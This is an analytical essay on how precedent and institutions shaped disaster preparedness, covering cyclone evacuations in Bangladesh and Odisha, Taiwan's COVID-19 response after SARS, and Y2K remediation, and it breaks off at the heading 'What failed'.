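The 1991 cyclone led donors to pay for many more shelters and made people readier to use them, which Bhola had only partly done. India Environment Portal's *The day the sea raged in* describes how, three years later, a villager named Hossain had to choose between his straw-and-bamboo house and a shelter. Many of his neighbours wanted to stay, but he and thousands of others went because they had learned from the 1991 cyclone to take the radio seriously. ADRC reports that in May 1997 a million people reached shelters before a strong cyclone that killed 193.

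Cyclone Sidr, a more severe test of the system, came ashore in the southwest on the night of 15 November 2007 with winds about as strong as those of the 1991 cyclone. Officials counted 3,406 dead, or 4,234 including the missing, though UNDRR puts the toll at 10,000 or more. The government said 3.2 million people, 40% of the coastal residents at risk, had left their homes.

Three months later, Paul's team interviewed the heads of 257 households in 13 villages in the four worst-hit districts. About 78% had heard the warning and 33% had evacuated. The government had begun issuing warnings five days before landfall and evacuation orders 27 hours before, but nearly 41% of respondents said the order reached them less than an hour before landfall.

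Some of the failures were simple. Megaphones and loudspeakers had no working batteries, and no shops in the villages sold batteries, so volunteers borrowed equipment from mosques. People upwind of a volunteer could not hear what he said. Nobody gave a warning in the village of Char Khali, where 74 of the 1,043 residents died while the shelter in the middle of the village stood empty.

Distance to a shelter had one of the strongest effects on evacuation. Of households within a mile of a shelter, 52% evacuated, compared with 8% of those further away. Most people left at the last moment and on foot, when a mile in the wind and rain was already too far. If distance caused the difference, a shelter within a mile of every home would have raised the overall evacuation rate from 33% to about 52%, and nearly half would still have stayed at home.

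Some of the people who stayed gave more than one reason. About 27% said there was no shelter in their area, 20% said it was too far, and 17% had gone to one and turned back because it was full. Nearly 19% blamed a false tsunami alarm two months earlier, when more than a million people had evacuated, and about 15% feared thieves. In Bagerhat, the closest of the four districts to the landfall, some people had gone to shelters a day early because forecasters expected the storm by noon. When it didn't come they went home, and it struck the following night.

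Households with livestock were also less likely to evacuate (27%, compared with 40% of those without). The government had built raised earth platforms called killas for the animals, but these stood apart from the shelters, so a family had to make two journeys. Many killas were overgrown and full of snakes, and owners doubted that an open mound would protect a cow in a cyclone. A cow may be most of a landless family's savings, so leaving it behind could mean losing them.

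The richest households were the least likely to leave, at 14%. Staying was sensible because they had the strongest houses, and they took in neighbours. An evacuation rate therefore understates how many people were safe, though it overstates the number when shelters are in poor condition.

It is unclear whether more people evacuated for Sidr than in 1991. Paul cites a figure of 30.5% of households for 1991, which would mean almost no change. Alam cites another study's figure of 3%. Perhaps one figure includes people who fled as the water rose and the other includes only those who left when told to. If Paul's figure is right, a higher evacuation rate explains little of the difference between the two death tolls, and most of it must be due to the quality of the shelters, the storm itself and the place it struck.

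### Odisha

A cyclone killed at least 10,000 people in the Indian state of Odisha, southwest of Bangladesh on the Bay of Bengal, on 29 October 1971. Despite that precedent, the state did not create a permanent disaster management authority until after 29 October 1999, when a "super cyclone", the strongest class on India's scale, killed about 10,000 more. The authority built shelters, trained volunteers and made evacuation a routine duty of district officials, with the declared aim of zero casualties.

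Officials moved roughly a million people before Cyclone Phailin in October 2013, and dozens died. They moved more than a million before Cyclone Fani in May 2019, with a similar death toll. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. official highlights how better preparation has shrunk disaster deaths* (2024) quotes Kamal Kishore, a former head of India's national disaster agency, who credits better warnings and community preparations. Hospitals, for instance, prepare for the extra births that come during a cyclone.

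Kishore helped to run the system he praises, but the evacuations were so large that it is hard to doubt they saved people. It is less clear how many they saved, because Phailin had very strong winds but a much lower surge than the 1999 cyclone, and drowning had been the main danger. Haque and colleagues also cite evidence that mangrove forests reduced the death toll in 1999, so the death rate from the same storm could differ greatly between villages.

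The state responded very differently to two disasters of about the same size, 28 years apart. By 1999, Odisha had more money, satellites had improved forecasts, and Bangladesh had shown that volunteers and shelters could work. The memory of a disaster seems to lead to lasting institutions only when some of these conditions are also present.

### Better protection or weaker storms?

Warnings may not explain all of the steep fall in death tolls. Haque and colleagues describe a hundredfold reduction in deaths between 1970 and 2007, using the highest common estimate of the toll from Bhola, the 1970 cyclone. They concede that no scientific evidence shows the precise effect of shelters, embankments or awareness campaigns, but write that these appear to have saved millions of lives. That figure is hard to believe, because Bhola killed half a million people at most and only a few storms of its strength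 have hit Bangladesh since.

Alam's list of storms suggests another part of the explanation.

| Cyclone | Wind (km/h) | Reported surge (m) | Deaths in Alam's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhola, 1970 | 223 | 6.1 to 9.1 | 300,000 |
| 1991 | 225 | 6.1 to 7.6 | 138,866 |
| Sidr, 2007 | 223 | 4.6 to 6.1 | 4,234 |
| Mahasen, 2013 | 100 | 1.1 | 17 |
| Roanu, 2016 | 128 | 1.2 to 1.5 | 26 |
| Mora, 2017 | 146 | 1.2 to 1.5 | 6 |

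The three deadliest storms had nearly the same wind speed, but Sidr's surge was about 1.5 metres lower than the one in 1991. Paul (2009), in *Why relatively fewer people died?*, adds that Sidr differed from the 1991 storm in how long it and its surge lasted, and in when and where it came ashore. Sidr crossed the edge of the Sundarbans, a vast mangrove forest, and destroyed almost a third of it.

Seo and Bakkensen (2016), in *Did adaptation strategies work?*, tried to separate such factors statistically, using 125 cyclone landfalls around the North Indian Ocean between 1990 and 2012. Leaving out two terms that made no significant difference, their main equation is

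ln(expected deaths) = constant − 0.03P − 0.029Y + 1.0S

where P is the lowest air pressure at the storm's centre in hectopascals (lower means stronger), Y is income per person in thousands of rupees, and S is the surge in metres. Each extra thousand rupees of income goes with about 3% fewer deaths. Seo and Bakkensen read the last term as a doubling of deaths for each metre of surge, but because the equation is logarithmic, a coefficient of 1 means that deaths rise by a factor of about 2.7.

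On that basis, a surge 1.5 metres lower would cut deaths by 75 to 80 per cent. By Alam's figures, the 1991 storm killed 33 times as many people as Sidr, so a sevenfold difference remains after allowing for the surge. If Chowdhury and colleagues are right about the 1991 toll, the remaining difference is only three- or fourfold. Warnings and shelters account for only part of that difference, along with embankments, forests and stronger houses. These estimates are rough because most storms in the data had surges far below those of 1991 and Sidr, and reported surge heights are unreliable. Chiu and Small found that tide gauges generally recorded smaller surges than the published ones.

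The two terms left out of the equation were population density and whether forecasters had a computer model of the surge. Having the model made no detectable difference to deaths. Seo and Bakkensen still conclude that forecasting tools worked, arguing that richer places and years were more likely to have them and also had fewer deaths. This doesn't follow, since richer people also have brick houses, roads and phones. But the test could hardly have detected a benefit, because forecasters had no surge model for any storm before 2002 and had one for every storm afterwards. The model's effect is therefore mixed up with the effects of everything else that changed. The average toll before and after that date also depends heavily on one catastrophe in each period, the 1991 cyclone and Cyclone Nargis in Myanmar in 2008.

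Chiu and Small reached a more cautious conclusion from 33 cyclones with casualty figures. Deaths did not correlate significantly with wind speed, hour of landfall, population density or surge when each was tested individually. The tide often affected the water level more than the surge did, and very few of the highest surges coincided with the highest tides. A storm may therefore kill few people because it arrived at low tide, and the government will then credit its warnings.

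Embankments had mixed effects. After Sidr, ADRC reported that earth embankments 5 to 6 metres high had probably held back some of the surge, with serious damage where they broke. But in Paul's survey, one in ten of the people who stayed at home said they had trusted the embankments to protect them. Since 2009, people have also been able to call a free phone service for forecasts, but nobody seems to have measured how many lives it has saved. Storm surges have become less deadly around the world, according to Physics World's *Deaths from storm surges have dropped* (2018), so part of the improvement in Bangladesh may have come from changes that many countries share.

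The low death tolls since Sidr are weaker evidence for the warning system than officials suggest. Before Mahasen in 2013, the government concentrated its warnings on Chittagong, but the storm turned and came ashore in rural Barisal. *Big Data for Social Sciences* (2017) records 17 deaths, mostly from falling trees, and notes that people hailed this as a major victory for early warning. But the storm was weak, and the warning had gone mainly to the wrong district. A better sign is that no fishermen died, since crews at sea had been among those the warnings missed before Sidr.

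UNDRR counts 5,500 shelters in Bangladesh and reports fewer than 30 deaths there from each of Cyclones Bulbul in 2019 and Amphan in 2020. Prothom Alo's *Disaster deaths decline but damage rises on hotter planet* reports that authorities and aid agencies in Bangladesh and Myanmar evacuated about 400,000 people before Cyclone Mocha in May 2023. But Alam points out that Sidr and the 1991 cyclone were Category 4 storms, and that none of that strength came ashore in Bangladesh between 2007 and 2023.

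Alam's team asked 362 residents aged 60 or older, all of whom had lived through several severe cyclones, what could still kill large numbers of people. They put missing or broken embankments first, a repeat of the 1991 cyclone second, and people's failure to leave after a warning third. Unlike these residents, most Bangladeshis are now too young to remember the 1991 cyclone.

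## Precedent as law and a command centre: Taiwan and COVID-19

Taiwan set up a command centre for epidemics in 2004, a year after severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) had killed fewer than 100 people there. Odisha, by comparison, lost about 20,000 people in two cyclones before it set up a permanent disaster authority. SARS came from southern China and infected more than 8,000 people worldwide, including 346 in Taiwan by one official count. *Policy Decisions and Use of Information Technology to Fight Coronavirus Disease, Taiwan* (Lin, Braund and colleagues, 2020) gives 37 deaths in Taiwan, while *How Can a Democracy Effectively Respond to COVID-19* (Wang, 2020) gives 73. The higher figure probably includes patients who had SARS but died of something else.

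According to Wang, 94% of Taiwan's known SARS infections happened inside hospitals. At Heping Hospital in Taipei, an infected laundry worker passed the virus to many others, and in April 2003 the authorities sealed the building with 930 staff and 240 patients inside. More than a hundred people caught SARS in that outbreak and dozens died. Doctors and nurses elsewhere resigned out of fear. *Enhancing Data Linkage to Break the Chain of COVID-19 Spread* records that some infected travellers concealed where they had been to avoid quarantine.

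Taiwan also faced SARS without being a member of the World Health Organization (WHO), which does not admit it because China claims the island. Taiwanese officials therefore had a strong reason to look for news of outbreaks themselves.

### What Taiwan built after SARS

Chen Chien-jen, an epidemiologist, took over Taiwan's health department at the height of the 2003 SARS crisis and was vice president when COVID-19 arrived. He told Taiwan Business TOPICS, in the article *Learning from the Past*, that in 2003 the disease control law was decades out of date and the Taiwan Centers for Disease Control (Taiwan CDC) lacked staff and equipment. His department trained the major medical centres in infection control, and they trained the regional hospitals, which trained the local ones. The training reached more than 700 hospitals in two weeks.

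The revised law lets the government set up a command centre that can direct ministries, state companies and the army. It also lets the government restrict travel, requisition goods and fine people who break quarantine, and it provides for stockpiles of protective equipment and for drills. Doctors learned to ask every patient about travel, occupation, contacts and clusters of illness.

Wang, Ng and Brook (2020) report in *Response to COVID-19 in Taiwan* that by January 2020 the government had 44 million surgical masks, 1.9 million N95 respirators and 1,100 isolation rooms with negative air pressure. That was fewer than two surgical masks per resident, so the stockpile could only be a stopgap while factories made more. Even an official who had forgotten SARS could still have used the masks and the government's legal powers, whereas on Simeulue each family had to keep the memory of 1907 alive.

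### Acting before scientists confirmed the danger

At about 2 a.m. on 31 December 2019, someone posted screenshots on PTT, a Taiwanese online bulletin board. They showed messages from Li Wenliang, a doctor in Wuhan, about "seven cases of SARS" linked to a market. Taipei Times (2020) reports that a Taiwan CDC doctor shared the post in a private chat an hour later. Philip Lo, the agency's deputy director, often got up at about 5 a.m. to look at reports, and the word "SARS" alarmed him. The post included a laboratory report with no date or official stamp, which Lo took as a sign that a doctor had leaked it straight after getting the result.

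Taiwan CDC wrote to WHO and its Chinese counterpart that day. WHO's contact point replied that it had passed the information to experts, and the Chinese agency sent a press release. Taiwanese inspectors began boarding flights from Wuhan the same day, before passengers could get off.

Taiwan CDC's *The facts regarding Taiwan's email to alert WHO to possible danger* (2020) says the government assumed from the start that the disease was spreading between people. But the agency published this in April, during a dispute over whether it had warned WHO. Its officials had sounded calmer at the start. In *CDC to check flights from Wuhan, plays down SARS rumors*, Lee and Chung (2020) quote the agency's director calling the inspections routine. Lo said the chance of SARS was low if Wuhan's health commission was right that there was no sign of spread between people. The agency also told the public to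 ignore unverified messages and warned of fines for misinformation, although one such message had alarmed its deputy director that same day.

The officials may have been calming the public while they prepared for the worst, or they may have been less sure than they later remembered. They had little information that other governments lacked, since Wuhan's commission had published a statement about 27 pneumonia cases that day. China did not confirm that the disease spread between people until 20 January.

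| Date | Step in Taiwan | Scale or cost |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December | Inspectors board flights from Wuhan | 12 flights a week |
| By 5 January | Doctors must report sick patients who have been to Wuhan | Laboratories test suspected cases for 26 viruses |
| 12 January | Laboratory introduces a four-hour test | One day after China released the virus's genome |
| 15 January | Government makes the disease notifiable | Doctors must report cases within 24 hours |
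| 20 January | Central Epidemic Command Center starts work | Several ministries under one commander |
| 22–23 January | Government bars Wuhan residents | 459 tourists lose their entry permits |
| 24 January | Government bans mask exports | Travellers may take out 250 masks at most |
| 6–7 February | Government bars Chinese nationals, then foreigners recently in China, Hong Kong or Macau | 2.71 million visitors had come from mainland China in 2019 |
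| 13 February | Government sets aside relief for businesses | NT$60 billion (US$2 billion) |

Nearly everything Taiwan did before 20 January used people and laboratories it already paid for. Taiwan CDC announced that by 5 January inspectors had checked 747 passengers and crew on eight flights. They found eight people with mild symptoms, including two with flu and one with a cold. If the Wuhan outbreak had died out, Taiwan would have lost little more than the inspectors' time. Costs rose steeply once the danger was clear, and the business relief alone came to about US$85 per resident.

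In mid-January Taiwan also sent experts to Wuhan, and they concluded that the disease could spread between people. This gave the government some evidence of its own a few days before China's announcement.

On 20 January a 55-year-old woman arriving from Wuhan told airport staff that she had a fever, a cough and shortness of breath. They sent her straight to hospital, and she became Taiwan's first confirmed case the next day. The United States announced its first case at the same time, in a man who had returned from Wuhan four days before he went into hospital. The Taiwanese system worked well here, but the woman was easy to detect because she had symptoms and reported them.

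### Five weeks of orders

The director of Taiwan CDC first headed the command centre, but the health minister soon took over and held daily briefings. Wang and colleagues list at least 124 actions between 20 January and 24 February. Officials added people's recent travel history to the national health insurance database in one day, so travellers could no longer hide their trips from a doctor, as some had in 2003.

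Demand for masks soon exceeded supply. Taiwan CDC advised healthy people that they needed masks only in hospitals and crowded, enclosed places, but many rushed to buy them. The government requisitioned mask factories' output, sent soldiers to work on the production lines and rationed adults to two masks a week. It spent about US$6.7 million on machines and other equipment.

People in home quarantine received daily phone calls, and the authorities tracked them through their phones. Local governments could deliver meals to those who lived alone. One couple paid a fine of NT$300,000 (US$10,000) for going out, and Taipei published the names of people it could not find.

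Public trust probably made all this easier. In a poll of 1,079 people in mid-February, more than 80% approved of the health minister's handling of the crisis. But Taiwan had only about 22 cases at the time, so people may have trusted the minister because the policy was working. The fines make it hard to know how many would have complied on trust alone.

### Which measures mattered

Taiwan's preparations suited SARS better than COVID-19. Cheng, Jian and colleagues (2020), in *Contact Tracing Assessment of COVID-19 Transmission Dynamics in Taiwan*, followed 2,761 close contacts of the first 100 confirmed patients. They analysed 22 infections among these contacts, 18 of them with symptoms. All 22 people were first exposed before the sixth day of the patient's illness, and none of the 852 contacts first exposed from the sixth day onward caught the virus. With SARS, the risk of transmission stays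 low until after the fifth day of illness, so a hospital can isolate most patients before they infect anyone. With COVID-19, a fever check often comes too late to prevent transmission. The study probably missed some silent infections, because most contacts were tested only if they developed symptoms.

*Comparison of Estimated Effectiveness of Case-Based and Population-Based Interventions on COVID-19 Containment* (Ng, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) estimated how much different measures reduced the reproduction number, R, which is the average number of people one infected person infects. An outbreak tends to grow when R is above 1 and die out when it is below 1. The researchers simulated chains of infection using delays from Taiwan's own records, including an average of five days between first symptoms and isolation. They assumed an R of 2.5 with no measures in place, then projected what would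 happen if 100 infected people got past the border.

| Measures | R | New cases a day after 60 days |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation, contact tracing and 14-day quarantine | 1.53 | 37,631 |
| Masks, hygiene and distancing | 1.30 | 481 |
| Both | 0.85 | 1.7 |

Neither set of measures could contain the virus alone. Tracing cut R by 39% and the public's precautions by 48%. If the two effects multiply, R falls from 2.5 to about 0.8 (2.5 × 0.61 × 0.52), close to the model's estimate.

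The sizes of Taiwan's clusters provide a simpler check. When R is below 1, each introduced case leads on average to a cluster of 1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1 − R) people. So R = 1 − 1/m, where m is the average cluster size. Taiwan's clusters averaged about 2.6 people, which gives an R of about 0.62. The two estimates differ a good deal, but both are below 1.

The effect of masks and distancing is the least certain estimate, because the model calculates it as the reduction left over after accounting for contact tracing. Influenza provides some independent evidence, since contact tracing for COVID-19 did not cover flu patients. The reproduction number for flu fell by 47% after 21 January, from 1.07 to 0.57, and cases fell earlier than in the two previous winters. That fits the estimate well, although a drop in travel may also have reduced flu.

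SARS had made masks familiar, but it is unclear how far this explains their use in 2020. Yen, Yen and colleagues surveyed 2,328 people for *Learning from the past* (2021). Two-thirds recalled wearing masks during SARS or the 2009 flu pandemic, while 99% reported wearing them indoors or on public transport in 2020. People who took most of the recommended precautions in 2020 were hardly more likely than the rest to recall wearing masks in the earlier outbreaks (67% against 65%). Most respondents were recruited online, and few people can reliably remember their habits from 17 years before.

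### An island with some luck

The model took the number of infected arrivals as given, but keeping that number small was a large part of Taiwan's success. From 21 March 2020, everyone arriving had to quarantine for 14 days. Of the 786 cases confirmed between then and the end of February 2021, 742 were imported, and most of these were diagnosed during or soon after quarantine.

Being an island helped Taiwan. *Impact of Covid-19 control strategies on health and GDP growth outcomes* (2025) examines 159 countries and territories that imposed the strictest border controls. Among the 39 islands, those that kept the controls longer tended to have lower excess mortality, or deaths above the number expected in normal times (a correlation of −0.62). The correlation was only −0.13 among the other 120. Deaths showed no clear relation in either group to how soon a government imposed the controls. This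 is some evidence against early action as an explanation, but the measure covers only the strictest controls, so it leaves out earlier steps such as officials boarding flights in December.

The virus could also have got past Taiwan's defences on several occasions. Officials were concentrating on airports when the cruise ship Diamond Princess docked on 31 January and about 2,700 passengers went ashore. The ship later had a large outbreak. *Containing COVID-19 Among 627,386 Persons in Contact With the Diamond Princess* gives in its title the number of people in Taiwan who might have met the passengers. None of those monitored had a confirmed infection after 14 days. In April, 744 sailors went ashore from a naval fleet and visited many cities before the authorities found that 36 of them carried the virus.

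Lin and colleagues report that in February officials used the insurance records to find 113 people with severe respiratory illness and test them for COVID-19. One tested positive and died the same evening, and three relatives were also infected. Investigators traced the infection to a traveller from China whom the border checks had missed.

With R below 1, outbreaks from such leaks would usually die out, so luck only partly explains the outcome. But the margin was small. Ng and colleagues calculate that masks and distancing had to bring R below 1.2, before any tracing, to give at least a 90% chance of eliminating 100 undetected infections. They estimate that these measures brought R to 1.3 in Taiwan, slightly above that threshold.

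### Why Toronto's SARS outbreak did not prepare Canada

Canada had the largest SARS outbreak outside Asia, centred on Toronto. Possamai's *How Canada Forgot The Lessons of SARS* reports that health workers made up 44% of the country's cases. Canada was still not nearly as quick as Taiwan to respond to COVID-19, which suggests that remembering a disaster is not enough to produce a fast response.

Canada also studied what had gone wrong during SARS, and the Ontario SARS Commission's *Spring of Fear* discussed the precautionary principle, the idea that officials should reduce a serious risk without waiting for scientific certainty. But the Auditor General of Canada's *Pandemic Preparedness, Surveillance, and Border Control Measures* (2021) found that the national public health agency had not updated all its plans or completed a planned exercise to test them. The agency used a risk assessment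 tool that was not designed for pandemics, and kept rating the risk as low even as cases began to grow exponentially, according to CTV News. The country's early warning network for epidemics issued no alert about the new virus.

By 16 March Canada had 401 confirmed cases, and its chief public health officer declared a serious health risk. According to a report by the House of Commons of Canada, the federal, provincial and territorial governments share responsibility for public health. Canada had the lessons in a report, but it had much less of the administrative structure needed to act on them than Taiwan, which had a single command centre with legal powers over the other agencies.

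The difference may have harmed Canadian hospital workers. In a report published by the Canadian Federation of Nurses Unions (2020), Possamai blames government mismanagement for endangering thousands of them and notes that infections among health workers in Taiwan were still in single digits at the end of July 2020. The union has an interest in this argument, and Possamai had been a senior adviser to the SARS Commission, but the auditor independently found many of the same failures to prepare.

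Other differences between Taiwan and Canada make the effect of precedent hard to isolate. Taiwan might have acted early even without SARS, because it is 130 kilometres from China, expected many travellers for the Lunar New Year and distrusted Beijing's statements about disease. The 2003 outbreak was also a national crisis in Taiwan, whereas most Canadians lived far from the hospitals it hit.

In *Combating the COVID-19 pandemic*, Ru, Yang and Zou (2020) tried to allow for such differences across many countries. In late January 2020, people in the 28 places outside mainland China that had seen SARS cases searched Google for "SARS" twice as much as people in 150 others. In the ten places with SARS deaths, people searched for it five times as much as people elsewhere. Governments with SARS experience also reacted faster as their own cases rose. The pattern held outside Asia and after adjusting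 for trade with China.

This is decent evidence that precedent makes people pay attention. It is weaker evidence that precedent leads to effective action, because Ru and colleagues counted only the strictest version of each policy, such as closing every school. Taiwan contained its first wave without closing every school or imposing a strict lockdown. Canada, one of the countries with SARS deaths, fell far short of their average.

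### What the extra time was worth

Taiwan ended 2020 with 808 confirmed cases and seven deaths, after going 253 days without a locally acquired case. Most of its people lived fairly normally while much of the world went through lockdowns.

In May 2021 the Alpha variant caused Taiwan's first large outbreak. *Experiences of foreign residents during COVID-19 pandemic in Taiwan* records 846 deaths by October. The outbreak then died down, and *The Collateral Effect of COVID-19* gives a total of only 853 deaths by 25 March 2022. Taiwan could still suppress the virus after it had spread widely, but it had failed to vaccinate people before the outbreak.

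Early action could not supply vaccines. In early 2020 Chen expected a vaccine from a Taiwanese company and American government scientists to be ready soon. By September Wang was listing vaccines as an unsolved problem for Taiwan as a non-member of WHO. Few people in Taiwan had been vaccinated when the Alpha variant arrived. More than a year with hardly any cases may also have made vaccination seem less urgent.

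Omicron, a far more contagious variant, spread across the island from April 2022. *Assessing Excess Mortality of Baby Boomers from the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Lin, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) compared deaths from all causes with the number expected from the 2015–2019 trend.

| Period | Deaths above or below expected | Percentage |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | −5,534 | −3% |
| 2021 | +3,775 | +2% |
| January to June 2022 | +9,108 | +10% |
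| June 2022 alone | +6,298 | +43% |

The fall in 2020 probably reflects fewer deaths from flu and accidents. The rise in 2021 is harder to explain, because COVID-19 accounted for fewer than 900 deaths that year. Some frail people who would normally have died of flu in 2020 may have died a year later, or the expected number of deaths may have been slightly too low.

Over the two and a half years to June 2022, Taiwan had about 7,350 more deaths than expected, or 1.6%. That total is too low for the whole pandemic because deaths were still far above normal when the data ended. About 30% of the excess deaths in May and June were not attributed to COVID-19, and the study suggests that a shortage of health workers contributed to them. Many older people were still unvaccinated more than two years after the flight inspections began.

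Hong Kong, which also had a severe SARS outbreak, followed a similar course. *Changes in all-cause and cause-specific excess mortality* gives 138 reported COVID-19 deaths there before Omicron and more than 10,700 during the 2022 Omicron outbreak, in a population about a third the size of Taiwan's.

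## Ownership and a fixed deadline: the year 2000 computer problem

Taiwan's officials acted early partly because they remembered SARS. The people who dealt with the year 2000 computer problem, also known as Y2K or the millennium bug, had no similar disaster to remember, but they knew the exact date the harm would come, and most knew whose job it was to prevent it. In the second half of the 1990s, companies and governments spent several hundred billion dollars checking and repairing computers that might misread the year 2000. Almost nothing serious went wrong on 1 January 2000, and people still disagree about whether the repairs were the reason.

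### How two digits could stop a computer

Computer memory was so expensive in the 1950s and 1960s that programmers saved space by storing only the last two digits of a year. According to *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, a report by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, these programmers expected the problem this would cause in 2000 to disappear as owners replaced their systems. Instead, later programmers built on the old code and kept the old records.

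A program that works out someone's age subtracts the year of birth from the current year. For a person born in 1965, this gave the right answer in 1999 (99 − 65 = 34), but in 2000 it gave 00 − 65 = −65. Bowen (2015), who works through a similar example, explains that the computer might stop with an error or carry on with a negative age. If the program ignored the minus sign, it would treat a 35-year-old as a 65-year-old and might start paying a pension.

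Some programs failed years before 2000 because they processed dates in or after that year. The UK Government's *Modernising Government in Action* (2000) describes a computer that in 1996 rejected a batch of tinned corned beef with a use-by year of 00 because it calculated that the tins were 96 years out of date.

The fault could also be in the chips inside pumps, traffic lights and factory equipment. *The Economics of Y2K and the Impact on the United States* (Brown and Campbell 1999), a Commerce Department study, explains that many of these chips measure elapsed time by subtracting a start time from an end time. A machine running at midnight might calculate a negative interval, or one of almost a century. If someone switched it off before midnight and on again afterwards, it would probably work normally, because the start and end times would fall in the same century. Engineers often couldn't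 tell which machines were at risk without testing them.

A business can usually cope when one computer fails, because the others still work. In *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, Thomas (2017) recalls fears that bank records, power and water would all fail at once, because so many systems had the same fault.

### Finding, fixing and testing

The most thorough repair was to expand the year to four digits in the program and in every stored record, so that the calculation became 2000 − 1965 = 35. Where that took too much memory or time, programmers used "windowing", which assigns each two-digit year to a century. The Conversation gives the example of a program that reads 00 to 50 as 2000 to 2050 and 51 to 99 as 1951 to 1999. It would calculate the correct age for the person born in 1965 but would read a birth year of 1945 as 2045, so a pension office would need a different cut-off. Windowing also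 only postpones the problem, in this example until 2051, and two systems with different cut-offs can misread each other's dates.

Brown and Campbell report that most of the money usually went on finding the faults and testing the repairs, rather than on changing the code. By some estimates, testing alone took up to half. Some experts found that 5% to 10% of repaired software still had a defect after extensive checks. The Union Pacific railway had 7,000 programs totalling 12 million lines of code, and expected the conversion to keep 100 people busy for a year.

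*A Call for Action*, a Canadian task force report from 1998, told every chief executive to list the organisation's systems, assess them, convert or replace the faulty ones, test the results and make contingency plans. It also told them to check that their key partners were ready. Even listing the systems was a large job, because most organisations had never had a complete list.

Engineers could test a copy of a system by setting its clock forward, an advantage that volcanologists and earthquake scientists lack.

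### Warnings that managers ignored

In *The Millennium Bug*, Anderson (1999) describes a warning from 1986, when he ran communications security at a bank that was replacing its branch accounting software. His boss noticed that the new package stored years as two digits and would start to fail in 1999, beginning with 180-day deposits. The bank would finish installing the package in 1990 and could use it for at most four years before having to start removing it. But the board had approved the plan, and senior managers would tolerate no opposition. The boss resigned in February 1987, and the bank later spent a fortune on the problem.

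Many specialists knew about the fault but didn't think it urgent. Capers Jones, a former IBM manager, told Columbia Engineering that people at IBM knew "pretty early", but that he paid little attention until the 1990s because software had other date problems too. Managers also had a reason to wait, since a manager who paid for repairs in 1986 would have had to explain the cost then, while a successor would enjoy the benefit 13 years later.

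A few organisations started early. Thomas, who led Deloitte Consulting's international work on the problem, writes in the Gulf Times that the New York Stock Exchange had finished a seven-year, $30 million repair by 1995. A British survey that year found that only 15% of senior managers were aware of the problem.

### Making someone responsible

In the following years, ignoring the problem became riskier for the people in charge. Thomas recalls auditors telling companies that they would not sign off the accounts without credible assurance that the business would survive beyond January 2000, a threat that was much harder for directors to ignore than a programmer's memo.

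Legislators put pressure on the regulators. In letters sent in February and April 1997, two US senators asked the six federal agencies that supervise financial institutions how ready they and their industries were. The Senate committee reports that the replies raised serious questions, and hearings began in July. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, reminded companies that the law against misleading investors covered their Y2K disclosures. The SEC also took action against brokers who failed to report on their readiness, according to the committee's final report, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000).

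Companies feared lawsuits as well. SCL's *Y2K*, published by a computer-law society, argues that firms whose safety-related systems failed would have had little defence, because the date was so easy to foresee. But this fear also made firms secretive. Anderson complains that suppliers answered customers' questions with letters that lawyers had worded to promise nothing. In October 1998 Congress limited the liability of companies that shared information in good faith, and in July 1999 it passed a second law to discourage frivolous lawsuits.

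Governments named the people responsible for their own computers. President Clinton told his cabinet in January 1998 that each agency head had to get their agency ready, and in February he created a council, chaired by John Koskinen, to coordinate the work. Congressman Stephen Horn issued quarterly report cards on the agencies. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) published its own progress reports, including *Progress on Year 2000 Conversion* (1999). GAO, the congressional audit office, records that OMB assigned a lead agency to each important programme that depended on several organisations. The lead agency had to bring its partners together and was asked to announce by autumn 1999 that the whole programme was ready.

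In Britain each department was responsible for its own repairs, and independent assessors rated 25 sectors of the national infrastructure by colour. The ratings sometimes improved quickly. In July 1999, 93% of local authorities were rated amber and 6% blue, which meant no risk of material disruption. By October all were blue. The authorities may have worked hard that summer, or the assessors may have become more lenient. The New Year would probably have been uneventful in either case, so it can't settle which explanation is right.

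Other countries started later. About 120 sent delegates to the first UN meeting on the problem in December 1998, and Koskinen thought probably half the delegates weren't sure why they were there. More than 170 countries sent delegates to the second meeting in June 1999, and by then nearly all had begun a serious national effort. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), a small body funded by the World Bank, passed information between countries.

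None of these bodies took over the repairs. Brown and Campbell explain that the US government insisted on leaving responsibility with each owner, because firms that expected a rescue might do less to protect themselves. In most cases the owner would also suffer first if a system failed. A shop whose tills stopped working, for example, would lose customers to its competitors. A power company's failure would hurt many others, so regulators focused most on such firms.

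Ownership was less clear inside large organisations. In a study of the US Air Force, the National Academies found that staff wanted control over their part of a network but tended to see a problem like Y2K as someone else's. In Britain, Anderson was shocked that the agency responsible for medical device safety refused to set up a clearing house for information on which models were safe, so hundreds of hospitals had to write separately to the same manufacturers.

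### What the deadline changed

Managers with faulty software gained no certainty by waiting, and each month's delay left less time for testing. Officials at Pinatubo, by contrast, could reasonably ask for clearer evidence before they emptied a city. The British prime minister, Tony Blair, called the date "non-negotiable". The Canberra Times' *Treasury's call for calm was lost in Y2K clamour* quotes Australian Treasury advice that firms knew the timing precisely, so they could plan other ways to keep production going until they fixed any fault. People moving to quantum-resistant cryptography have no such date to plan around, because nobody knows when a quantum computer will be able to break today's codes.

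The managers at Anderson's bank had known the date in 1986 but had not acted on it. People acted when the date was close enough to fall within the careers of those in charge, and when someone set earlier deadlines that they could miss. British departments, for example, had to have initial contingency plans by January 1999 and tested ones by the end of October.

The deadline also forced organisations to set priorities. Most identified the systems they could not operate without and left many of the others until the last minute or the new year.

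### What the repairs cost

Nobody added up the costs in a consistent way. Brown and Campbell's estimate for the United States comes to about $365 per resident. Most of the other estimates are in the Senate committee's final report.

| Source of estimate | What it covers | US$ billion |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department | United States | About 100 |
| Gartner Group, a consultancy | United States | 150 to 225 |
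| International Data Corporation | United States | 134 |
| International Data Corporation | World | 320 |
| International Y2K Cooperation Center | World, private sector only | 200 |
| *Newsweek* journalist | World | 500 |

Some of this money bought things organisations would have needed anyway. One region of the British customs service found it could do without almost 60% of its local administrative systems. The National Academies cite a study showing that companies that had invested heavily in computing before 2000 were better placed to do business online afterwards.

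Government Executive's *Y2K costs government, businesses $100 billion* (1999) quotes US commerce secretary William Daley as saying the potential cost of doing nothing was "far greater". Whether he was right depends on what would have happened if the systems had not been repaired.

### What failed

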